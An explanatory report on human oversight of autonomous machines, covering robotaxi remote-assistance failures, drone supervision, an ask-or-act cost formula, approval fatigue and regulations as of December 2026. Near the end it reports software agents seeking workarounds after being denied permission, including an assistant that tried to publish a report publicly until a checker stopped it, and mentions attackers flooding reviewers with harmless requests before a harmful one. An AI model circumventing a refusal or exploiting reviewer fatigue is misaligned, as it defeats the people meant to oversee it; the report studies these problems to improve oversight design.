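Waymo apologised at a hearing in March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists Waymo's remedies as changes to the driving software, more training for hotline staff, and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. The software now alerts cars to regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should prevent many of the requests that caused the backlog, but it won't help much in an earthquake or a flood, when the cars will make different requests. Waymo would not tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

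Zoox's letter to Markey describes a more general safeguard. The company tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if they are overloaded, brings in more of them, transfers requests to another centre or makes fewer taxis available. Making fewer taxis available limits new demand, but a company has to do it early, while the cars already on the road can still return to base. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with each fleet's size, and exercises to test those plans. Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous systems at George Mason University, saw a need to regulate remote assistance itself, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

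### Austin, 12 January 2026

Three weeks later, a person responded promptly to a query from a Waymo vehicle but gave the wrong answer. The account below comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo taxi in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, so Texas law required drivers to stop. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

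A Waymo taxi sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No." The taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had recalled its software the previous month over similar incidents.

The taxi's first decision was correct, and it would probably have stayed put longer if the agent had not replied. Markey's office cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice. That assurance is more convincing when a car can check the advice against its own sensors. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter it. The taxi in Austin had requested help with what it was unsure of, so it had little basis for rejecting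 the answer.

The NTSB has not yet established why the agent said no. Markey's office raised the possibility that the agent had no US driving licence or had a slow connection, but the agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing was not the cause. Waymo judges its agents on speed as well as accuracy, which could encourage haste, though nothing published so far shows that it did here.

More agents would have shortened the queue in San Francisco. In Austin an agent was available, so extra staff would have helped only if Waymo had used them to check that agent's answer. A second opinion would suit this question because a wrong "no" endangers children, while a wrong "yes" only makes the taxi wait briefly. But it would double the work for each such request, and two agents with the same training and video might make the same mistake.

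Both cases show the weakness of a shared reserve. A company may have someone available to help each of its 3,000 cars, but all the cars share the same 70 agents, so this help is dependable only if the cars need it at different times. An error in the agents' training would also affect every car that sent them the same question. In its safety case, the company therefore has to treat the pool of agents as a possible common cause of failure.

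### One pilot, many drones

Drone companies face the same staffing problem. Under the US rules for small drones, one person may not fly more than one at a time without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The number of drones the FAA allows per pilot depends on the operation. It grants waivers for light shows, in which one pilot may launch hundreds of drones on planned paths, and it has approved delivery operations in which one pilot oversees a dozen or more aircraft.

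Studies have described teams that needed two or three people for a single robot, and others in which one person controlled 12 to 16. Cummings and her colleagues found that controlling the larger numbers depends on how much of the flight control, navigation and payload management the machines do themselves. A pilot can manage many drones if the job is only to approve changes to a mission, but just one if it includes steering.

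In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight that would move away from one pilot per aircraft. An operations supervisor would be responsible for all of a company's flights, and flight coordinators would monitor them and intervene when necessary.

Drones have less traffic to deal with than taxis but cannot wait as long. A taxi can stand at a junction for half an hour, although it may block an ambulance, whereas a hovering drone uses up its battery. Suppose a storm approaches while one pilot is overseeing 20 drones, each with ten minutes of battery left. If redirecting each drone takes a minute, the pilot can redirect only ten before the batteries run out. The company therefore has to give every drone a landing plan it can carry out by itself, or give the pilot a single command that lands them all, with enough landing sites for the whole group.

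## When should a machine stop and ask?

A drone with ten minutes of battery left can't wait long for a busy pilot, so its designers have to decide beforehand when it should ask for help and what it should do if nobody answers. They do this by defining check-in points, which are moments or conditions at which a machine must report, ask or wait for permission. Designers need enough of these points to give people a chance to prevent mistakes, but not so many that people stop reading the questions.

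### Seven triggers

| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before a mission | A pilot approves a drone's route along a pipeline | Conditions may change after take-off |
| On leaving the operational design domain | A taxi designed for dry streets meets snow | The machine has to recognise the change |
| On low confidence | A warehouse robot can't tell a box from a kneeling person | A confident mistake triggers nothing |
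| Before an irreversible act | A demolition robot is about to cut a beam | Somebody has to list such acts in advance |
| After a set time without contact | An underwater vehicle surfaces after six silent hours | Harm may come before the time is up |
| After an incident | A robot arm hits something and waits for an inspection | A sensor has to register the incident |
| At periodic review | Engineers read a month of a ship's steering logs | The harm in the logs has already happened |

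A machine that misinterprets a scene may also assign too much confidence to its interpretation, so a trigger based on low confidence can fail to stop it. Dangerous machines therefore need some triggers, such as timers, that work even when the machine has misinterpreted its surroundings.

A trigger determines only when a machine should ask. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) also considers who should answer, what kind of answer they may give, and which channel carries the question. The paper is about office software, but the same choices matter on a ship, where an urgent question about the engine needs a faster channel than email.

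### The ask-or-act rule

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, review several ways to decide when a machine should hand a decision to a person. It can ask whenever it is uncertain, whenever a mistake could do serious harm, or whenever asking has the better expected result. The third method takes in the other two, and a simple version of it needs six quantities:

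- p is the chance that the planned act is wrong, and L is the cost if it is.
- m is the chance that the person misses the error.
- c is the cost of waiting for an answer.
- r is the chance that the person blocks a right act, and F is the cost of that.

The benefit of asking is that the person may catch a wrong act, which saves pL(1 − m) on average. The machine pays c every time it asks, and sometimes the person stops it from doing something sensible. Asking pays when

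pL(1 − m) > c + (1 − p)rF

Suppose a warehouse robot is about to lift a pallet that may be badly stacked. There is a 2% chance that the load will fall and do £1,000 of damage. A person looking at the camera image would miss the problem one time in ten. Waiting for an answer costs £5, and the person wrongly refuses 5% of good lifts, at a cost of £50 each. Asking therefore prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.9 = £18 and has an expected cost of 5 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 50 = £7.45, so the robot should ask. If other robots are queueing behind it and waiting costs £20, the expected cost rises to £22.45 and asking is no longer worthwhile.

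The table changes one quantity at a time and shows where the answer flips.

| Quantity | In the example | Asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the act is wrong (p) | 2% | below 0.8% |
| Cost of a wrong act (L) | £1,000 | below £414 |
| Chance the person misses it (m) | 10% | above 63% |
| Cost of waiting (c) | £5 | above £15.55 |
| Chance of a wrong refusal (r) | 5% | above 27% |
| Cost of a wrong refusal (F) | £50 | above £265 |

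Companies rarely know these quantities well. To show that the robot's error rate is below 0.8%, engineers would need about 375 lifts in a row without a mistake, in conditions like those of the next lift. The cost of waiting depends on traffic and on how many other machines are asking. The person probably misses errors most often on the pallets the robot misjudges, because both rely on the same camera.

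The rule also treats each request separately, even though each one leaves the reviewer with less attention for the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical safeguards, one that sends its reviewer five requests a day and another that sends five hundred. The second is much more likely to let a dangerous request through. A company that counted only the seconds each answer took would therefore ask too often.

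In a long job, an early mistake can spoil all the work that depends on it. If each of 30 steps has a 2% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 45%. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when software agents should pause for confirmation by weighing the time people spend checking against the time they would spend redoing work. Compared with a single check at the end, this schedule reduced task time by about 14%, and 39 of 48 participants preferred it. Those participants could redo a faulty step, but a robot can't undo a hole drilled in the wrong place, so it needs a check before drilling, even if the job takes longer.

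### While the machine waits

A machine that can't safely continue enters its minimal risk condition. For a car, this usually means stopping. SAE's standard defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the definition doesn't require the remaining risk to be the lowest possible. A car that stops in a tunnel may meet the definition and still be in danger.

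Other machines have no equivalent of parking:

- An aeroplane can circle while it waits, but only until its fuel runs low. A drone can hover, fly home or land.
- A large ship may travel several kilometres before it stops, and then wind and current carry it along. In open water it can drift for hours, but near rocks it may have to keep its engines running.
- A nuclear power plant can stop its chain reaction within seconds. The fuel continues to give off heat, at first about 6% of full power, so the cooling pumps have to keep working. The shutdown also removes the plant's output from the grid.

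Designers also have to decide whether silence means "stop", as at level 5 of the ten-level scale, or "proceed", as at level 6. The better default is usually the outcome that is easier for people to correct. If nobody answers, the warehouse robot should leave the pallet on the floor, but a controller that wants to cut the feed to an overheating chemical reactor should cut it.

When nobody answers, the machine may be unable to detect whether the person is thinking, asleep or unaware of the question. Scerri and colleagues dealt with this problem in an office system whose software assistants rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a research group. In an early version, an assistant either acted alone or asked and waited. This failed badly because a user who didn't reply could hold up everyone else. They replaced it with planned sequences in which an assistant might ask the user, delay the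 meeting to give the user longer to reply, and then decide by itself. A delivery robot could similarly ask one operator, move off the pavement, ask a second operator and, if neither replied, return to its depot.

Their system made thousands of such decisions over six months. Some users still wanted certain decisions always to come to them, so the researchers added fixed constraints that overrode the calculation. Physical machines need such constraints too, as a crash in San Francisco showed.

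### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Koopman reconstructs what happened next from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The light turned green, and a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The taxi had tracked her throughout, but it predicted that she would clear its lane in time and kept accelerating. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and threw her in front of the taxi. The taxi could still have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, but it braked about half a second later, struck her at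 30 km/h and ran over her with its front wheel.

The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and directed the car to pull over to the kerb. The taxi dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It stopped because a wheel was slipping against her legs and the software detected a problem with the car's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

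Remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact. They could see and hear what was happening, but the taxi was already pulling over.

According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car moved after the impact because its software was wrong about where the pedestrian was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. Exponent also accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

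A low-confidence trigger would have been little help, because the software had settled on the wrong explanation. A fixed rule that the car must stay still after any collision until a person has looked would have worked without a correct explanation. The ask-or-act rule supports this requirement. If moving with someone under the car costs £1 million, blocking the lane costs £20, and the other quantities are as in the warehouse, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a trapped person is more than about one in 40,000.

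Koopman also concludes that a brief wait for remote assistance would have been justified. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move promptly because the city had criticised it for stranded taxis that blocked traffic. Stalled cars do disrupt traffic, as Waymo's did during the 2025 blackout, but that disruption was tiny compared with the harm that moving could do. Asking would not have guaranteed a good answer, however. The remote staff described the crash to colleagues as a minor collision, and a bystander, not Cruise, called the emergency services.

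Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 sets of its driving software. The company estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It changed the collision-detection software and said a car with the update would have stayed where it was. A fault this rare would probably not appear in ordinary test driving, which is another reason to prefer a fixed rule.

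Cruise played regulators a video of the crash but did not tell them about the dragging, and problems with the video connection kept some of them from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

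In a later collision, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi travelling at 27 km/h in Santa Monica braked but hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stationary cars. This time, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the taxi stopped in its lane almost at once. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the taxi to the kerb. The girl had minor injuries. The investigation is still open, and the NTSB has not said whether the software was required to wait or would have moved by itself.

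### When approval becomes routine

The most detailed figures on approval come from programming assistants, which ask the user before they run a command. Users of Claude Code, an assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the assistant shows them before it starts a job, which suggests that people review a few large requests more carefully than many small ones.

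Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with an assistant and, partway through, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and the company used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with the checker. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

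Other experiments give lower miss rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's requests one by one approved 40% of those that went beyond their instructions. If the person checking the pallet missed errors that often, asking would still pay, with a benefit of £12 against a cost of £7.45. At the 86% miss rate of Anthropic's testers, the benefit would be only £2.72. A mine controller watching a 300-tonne truck may take more care than a programmer, but a company that relies on approvals needs to measure how often its own reviewers miss errors.

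People also find ways to avoid the questions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses the danger that an attacker could exploit the same weakness by flooding a reviewer with harmless requests before sending a harmful one. Microsoft and others have argued for asking people only about uncertain or high-impact actions.

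### The wording of the question

A request to send a file to an approved auditor looks harmless unless the reviewer knows the file contains data the user wanted to keep private. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers requests like this in one of four forms. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

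| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

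Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence produced a gain of about 8 percentage points over the plain log after adjustment, but the margin of error includes zero.

Better wording can make a question worth asking. With the volunteers' error rates, the warehouse robot's short description would cost £9.08 and bring a benefit of £9.00, while stating the consequence would cost £11.94 and bring £15.17. That advantage would disappear if the extra 17 seconds of reading added more than about £3 to the cost of waiting.

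Before the Waymo taxi passed a school bus in Austin, it asked, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The question combined two facts, so a "no" could mean the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its lights were off. The taxi also didn't state that it would drive past if the answer was "no". The NTSB has not said whether the wording contributed to the mistake. A safer version might be "Are the bus's stop arms out? If you answer no, the taxi will pass it."

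A refusal also needs clear limits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that software agents look for workarounds when someone denies them permission. For example, when an upload failed, an assistant at Anthropic tried to publish the report on a public website, but an automatic checker stopped it. Similarly, a truck barred from one ramp could choose another with the same fault unless the refusal covers both.

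### Reviewing the logs afterwards

Asynchronous review avoids many of these interruptions. It comes too late to prevent the first accident, but it can reveal a recurring fault. Suppose a fault affects one trip in 100, and reviewers would recognise it if they saw it. A random sample of 40 trips has a 33% chance of including an affected trip, and twelve such samples together have a 99% chance. If the fault affects one trip in 10,000, twelve samples have only about a 5% chance.

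Reviewers also have to stay interested. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-month study of eight university tutors who checked an AI study assistant's conversations with 159 students. The 2,493 interactions were far too many to watch live, and each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the workload manageable and liked choosing their own methods, but they also found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

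After two months, the researchers let tutors filter conversations and share interesting ones with each other, and revised the assistant's instructions once based on the tutors' comments. The filter made the work less monotonous, and sharing gave the tutors a sense of community, but the tutors remained unsure whether their reviews mattered. They also contradicted one another, and one tutor noticed that he had judged similar behaviour in opposite ways. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for the lack of a standard, because somebody has to decide how the assistant should behave.

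The study describes how eight people experienced the work but didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors they caught. Still, a company that reviews its vehicles' logs could avoid the same complaints by setting a written standard, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians, and telling reviewers which software changes their reports led to.

### Check-in points for a haul truck

Suppose a mine runs driverless trucks that carry 300 tonnes of rock from a digger to the edge of a tip, on roads closed to the public. The table gives one possible set of check-in points. The numbers are illustrative, and a real mine would base them on its own roads, brakes and records.

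| Trigger | When the truck or its operator must check in | While waiting | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a mission | At the start of each shift, a controller approves the roads, speeds and tip areas | The truck stays parked | It stays parked |
| Leaving the operational design domain | Dust or rain cuts the sensors' range to less than the stopping distance | It slows and stops, clear of junctions if possible | It stays there |
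| Low confidence | An object over 20 cm high blocks the road and the software can't identify it | It stops short of the object | Dispatch software reroutes other trucks and calls a field crew after five minutes |
| Irreversible act | The truck is about to tip the first load at a new or altered edge | It stops well back from the edge | It takes the load to another approved tip |
| No contact | The network signal has been missing for three seconds | It brakes to a stop | It stays there until a controller confirms that the road is clear |
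| Incident | It hits something, tilts suddenly or loses grip without explanation | It stays exactly where it is | Someone goes to look |
| Periodic review | Each week, engineers read every emergency stop and refusal, and 40 random trips | The trucks keep working | If the review is a week late, the speed limit falls |

A truck on a closed road that gets no reply should nearly always stop, because it endangers few people while parked. The main exception is under an unstable rock face, where a controller may have to move a stopped truck before anyone can inspect it.

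If every load required approval, forty trucks that each make 30 trips a day would produce 1,200 requests a day, and the controllers would soon approve them out of habit. Asking only about new or altered edges might produce ten a day.

The object in the road shows how the ask-or-act rule can shape a trigger. The rule can be rearranged to give the error chance above which asking pays:

p > (c + rF) / (L(1 − m) + rF)

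If a sharp rock would destroy a £40,000 tyre, waiting costs £40, a needless refusal costs £200 and happens 5% of the time, and the controller misses one rock in five, the threshold for asking is about one in 640. Software can rarely estimate its chance of error that precisely, so the table also uses the object's height, which a laser scanner can measure. The question on the controller's screen should include the consequence, for example that the truck will drive over the object if the controller answers "clear".

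The person who answers a machine's request should not gain from approving it, so a controller whose bonus depends on tonnes moved is a poor choice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this separation and also suggest rotating people between tasks to prevent fatigue.

After a few months, the mine may find that controllers approve nearly every request of one type. Cheng and Cheng see repeated approval as a possible sign that a decision is safe to automate. But *Let the Agent Do It?* describes programmers who clicked through familiar requests out of habit or to save time. Before removing the check-in point, the mine should compare the controllers' answers with recorded video of the road.

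## What do laws and standards require of human oversight?

The mine in that example chose its own check-in points, but companies that sell driverless trucks or run driverless taxis must also satisfy regulators. Some rules require a design that lets a person intervene, and others require a qualified person to be available. A few limit how many machines one person may oversee. The newest road rules set a safety result and let the company decide how to reach it. Several of these rules were not yet binding in December 2026, because lawmakers had postponed them or regulators had not finished them.

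### A design that lets a person intervene

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The design must enable the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
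- stop the system in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation would break this rule if it gave an operator a stop button but disciplined her for pressing it.

High-risk systems include software that serves as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Their developers originally had until August 2026 to comply. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the uses with the 2027 deadline. Freshfields attributes the delay partly to the technical standards that developers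 need to demonstrate compliance, which were not going to be ready. The European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also still in draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their developers change the design significantly. This matters for power grids, where control software may run for decades.

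Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, aircraft or trains. The EU approves these under separate laws, and the Commission has to take Article 14 into account when it writes new AI requirements under those laws. Article 14 may not apply directly to factory robots either. Freshfields includes machinery among the products with the 2028 date, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amending regulation also changed the EU's Machinery Regulation, so robot makers have to read both laws.

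The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless mining trucks, to have a *supervisory function* where relevant. This function lets a person receive information and alerts from the machine remotely. The supervisor may use it only to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see the area where it works, directly or on a screen. The machine must not run when the function is off. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, because the machine's own safety functions must protect people nearby.

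Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense, last revised in January 2023, also regulates design. It requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise this judgment before launch by choosing the target area, the time limit and the type of target, so a person doesn't have to approve each shot. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is anticipatory oversight. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

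### A qualified person

Since July 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have a *technical supervisor*, a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres from a distance. Suppose a broken-down van blocks a lane, and a driverless bus could pass it only by crossing a solid line. The bus stops, proposes the manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor approves, the bus carries out the manoeuvre itself. The supervisor must also contact the passengers when the bus enters a minimal risk condition.

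The supervisor does not have to watch the bus continuously, but the bus must recognise its own limits and reach a minimal risk condition by itself, even if the radio link fails. A 2022 ordinance required supervisors to have a driving licence and either an engineering degree or a technician's qualification. An engineering background would help a supervisor interpret a fault message, but it is less relevant to judging whether a school bus has its lights on.

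California's Assembly Bill 1777, whose requirements took effect in July 2026, focuses on letting emergency crews reach a person. Companies must staff a dedicated phone line, fit each driverless car with a two-way voice link, and be able to immobilise or move the car. When officials send a message closing an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. These requirements would have helped in the San Francisco blackout only if Waymo had had enough staff to answer its hotline.

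The FAA's 2025 proposal for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight would make the operations supervisor the "final authority" over all of a company's aircraft, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. The supervisor could qualify through training or experience and would not need a specific FAA certificate, as Drone U's *New FAA Regulations* explains. Each flight coordinator could oversee several drones at once, according to AirData's *Part 108*.

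The FAA sent its final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026 without making the contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still going on as of 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until the rule takes effect, most companies need individual permission. In November, for example, the FAA issued a waiver for a drone to fly from the Louisiana coast to a Shell platform (RTTNews, 2026, *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America*).

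The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea still require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". A working group of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who could be on shore but must have the means to intervene. The IMO scheduled a voluntary code for adoption in May 2026 and plans a mandatory one that would take effect in 2032. Intervening from shore is more realistic than catching a car's braking error, because the master may have several minutes to prevent a collision in open water.

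### A limit on machines per person

Few rules limit how many machines one person may oversee. The US limit of one small drone per pilot is an exception. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that, without a waiver, the pilot or an observer must also keep the drone in sight.

China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that require at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis. WeRide and Pony AI have reported far more cars per operator than that, so they may be counting different staff or relying on local permissions. A fixed ratio is easy for an inspector to check, but it doesn't show how busy the operator is. A limit on how long a car may wait for an operator to respond would address that more directly.

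EU rules require at least two pilots on each commercial jet and larger turboprop. Manufacturers have explored letting one fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that, with today's cockpits, this arrangement could not be adequately shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The study's concerns were that the lone pilot might fall ill or asleep, that nobody would cross-check their actions, and that a colleague woken in an emergency would need time to become alert. More automation would not solve these problems if the aircraft still depended on the pilot when the automation failed.

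### A safety result, however reached

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. The government must write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Some vehicles will have a *user-in-charge*, who must take over when the vehicle asks. The others will have a licensed operator, whose detailed duties the government will set in regulations. The government has aimed to bring the full system into operation in the second half of 2027.

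The United Nations' vehicle forum adopted a similar approach on 24 June 2026. It approved two texts with the same technical requirements because countries belong to different agreements. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that UN Regulation 185 lets countries recognise each other's approvals, while a parallel text serves countries such as the United States that let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both texts require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its operational design domain.

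The UN texts divide driving features by whether they need a person. One type may ask a *fallback user* to take over, but must first check that this person is ready. If the person doesn't respond, the vehicle has to bring itself to a safe, controlled state. The other type has no fallback user, so it must always bring the vehicle to that state itself. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes telling manufacturers that both types must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving their operational design domain.

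Regulation 185 was not yet in force in December 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries that they had six months to object. The regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

A manufacturer demonstrates the result with a safety case, an audited safety management system, and monitoring of its vehicles in service. The rules rely on these more than on strict tests with pass marks, a co-chair of the group that drafted them said, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer can therefore include remote staff in its safety case, but the rules give little guidance on how to assess them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* describes a proposal that the drafters distinguish between monitoring, assistance and intervention. According to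 the proposal, Regulation 185 refers to remote activities 19 times but defines only remote termination.

The drafters could not agree on definitions. One suggestion in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* is to explain that "remote intervention" means support for a system that continues to perform the whole driving task. This would cover a Waymo agent who proposes a path, but not a Tesla employee who steers. The forum could adopt its guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

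The US federal road-safety agency is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving one topic at a time. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency will take comments on the topics until 31 July 2027.

### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Applies to | What a person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | In force, but the duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk AI, including safety software for power grids | Understand, override and safely stop the system |
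| EU Machinery Regulation | Adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 | Autonomous mobile machines | Receive alerts, then start, stop or move the machine to safety |
| German Road Traffic Act | In force since July 2021 | Driverless vehicles in approved areas | Approve manoeuvres, switch the vehicle off, contact passengers |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law since May 2024, full system due in late 2027 | Vehicles authorised as self-driving | Take over on request, if the vehicle has a user-in-charge |
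| California Assembly Bill 1777 | Requirements in effect since July 2026 | Driverless cars | Talk to emergency crews, immobilise or move the car |
| UN Regulation 185 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Vehicles with automated driving systems | Take over on request, if the feature needs a fallback user |
| Chinese transport guidelines | Issued as a trial in December 2023 | Driverless taxis | Supervise remotely, with at most three cars each |
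| US small-drone rule (Part 107) | In force since 2016 | Most commercial drones | Fly one drone at a time and keep it in sight, unless the FAA grants a waiver |
| US rule on flights beyond sight (Part 108) | Final version under review on 3 December 2026 | Routine long-range drone flights | Monitor flights and intervene, under the 2025 proposal |
| EU air operations rules | In force | Commercial jets and larger turboprops | Fly the aircraft, with a second pilot |
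| IMO code for autonomous ships | Voluntary code scheduled for May 2026, mandatory one planned for 2032 | Cargo ships | Command the ship, from on board or on shore, and intervene |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Revised in January 2023 | US autonomous weapons | Exercise judgment over the use of force |

None of these rules sets a maximum share of dangerous errors that an overseer may miss.

### Naming an overseer

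Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers often add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses without asking whether the two will work well together. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person may be better than software at recognising an unusual scene, but perhaps not after watching uneventful driving for three hours. The three law professors disagree about how far to trust algorithms and don't argue for or against giving any particular decision to a machine, but they agree that regulators should regulate the whole system of person and machine.

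They also want lawmakers to state the human overseer's purpose, and they distinguish nine possible roles. An overseer might correct errors, keep a service going when the machine fails, slow a process down, or be there to take responsibility. These roles need different people and equipment. Germany's technical supervisor has to judge manoeuvres, deal with technical faults and reassure passengers, so one set of qualifications may not suit the whole job.

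Crootof and colleagues use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. They find better models in the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. US nuclear regulators, for example, examine the design of the control room and license the individual operators, who train and take tests in simulators.

The EDPS, the EU's own data-protection supervisor, reached a similar conclusion in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. It lists assumptions that often prove false, such as that a machine will hand over control when it meets something unusual, or that its advice won't influence the person checking it. An overseer may also have formal authority but be afraid to use it in case the machine is right. In England's 2020 exam-grading scandal,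 an advisory group reviewed the grading algorithm but had no power to change it.

The EDPS gives most weight to oversight in real time, because a person can then stop an output before it does harm. This makes sense for the decisions it mainly discusses, such as welfare claims, which can wait for a reviewer. The EDPS considers human judgment useful in a self-driving car only if the person has enough time and a suitable display.

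Regulators have partly answered these criticisms. The final AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, which the 2021 draft did not. The German law requires the vehicle to reach safety by itself, so it doesn't rely on the supervisor's reflexes. The UN rules require the manufacturer to show that the vehicle is safe and keep reporting on how it performs, rather than assuming that a person makes it safer.

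These answers are stronger for roads than for high-risk AI in general. Article 14 requires the design to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily remove it. In Anthropic's experiment, test subjects approved dangerous commands, and a training course and a stop button from their employer would not have been enough to make them reliable overseers. Until the technical standards are ready, developers also have little guidance on how much oversight is enough.

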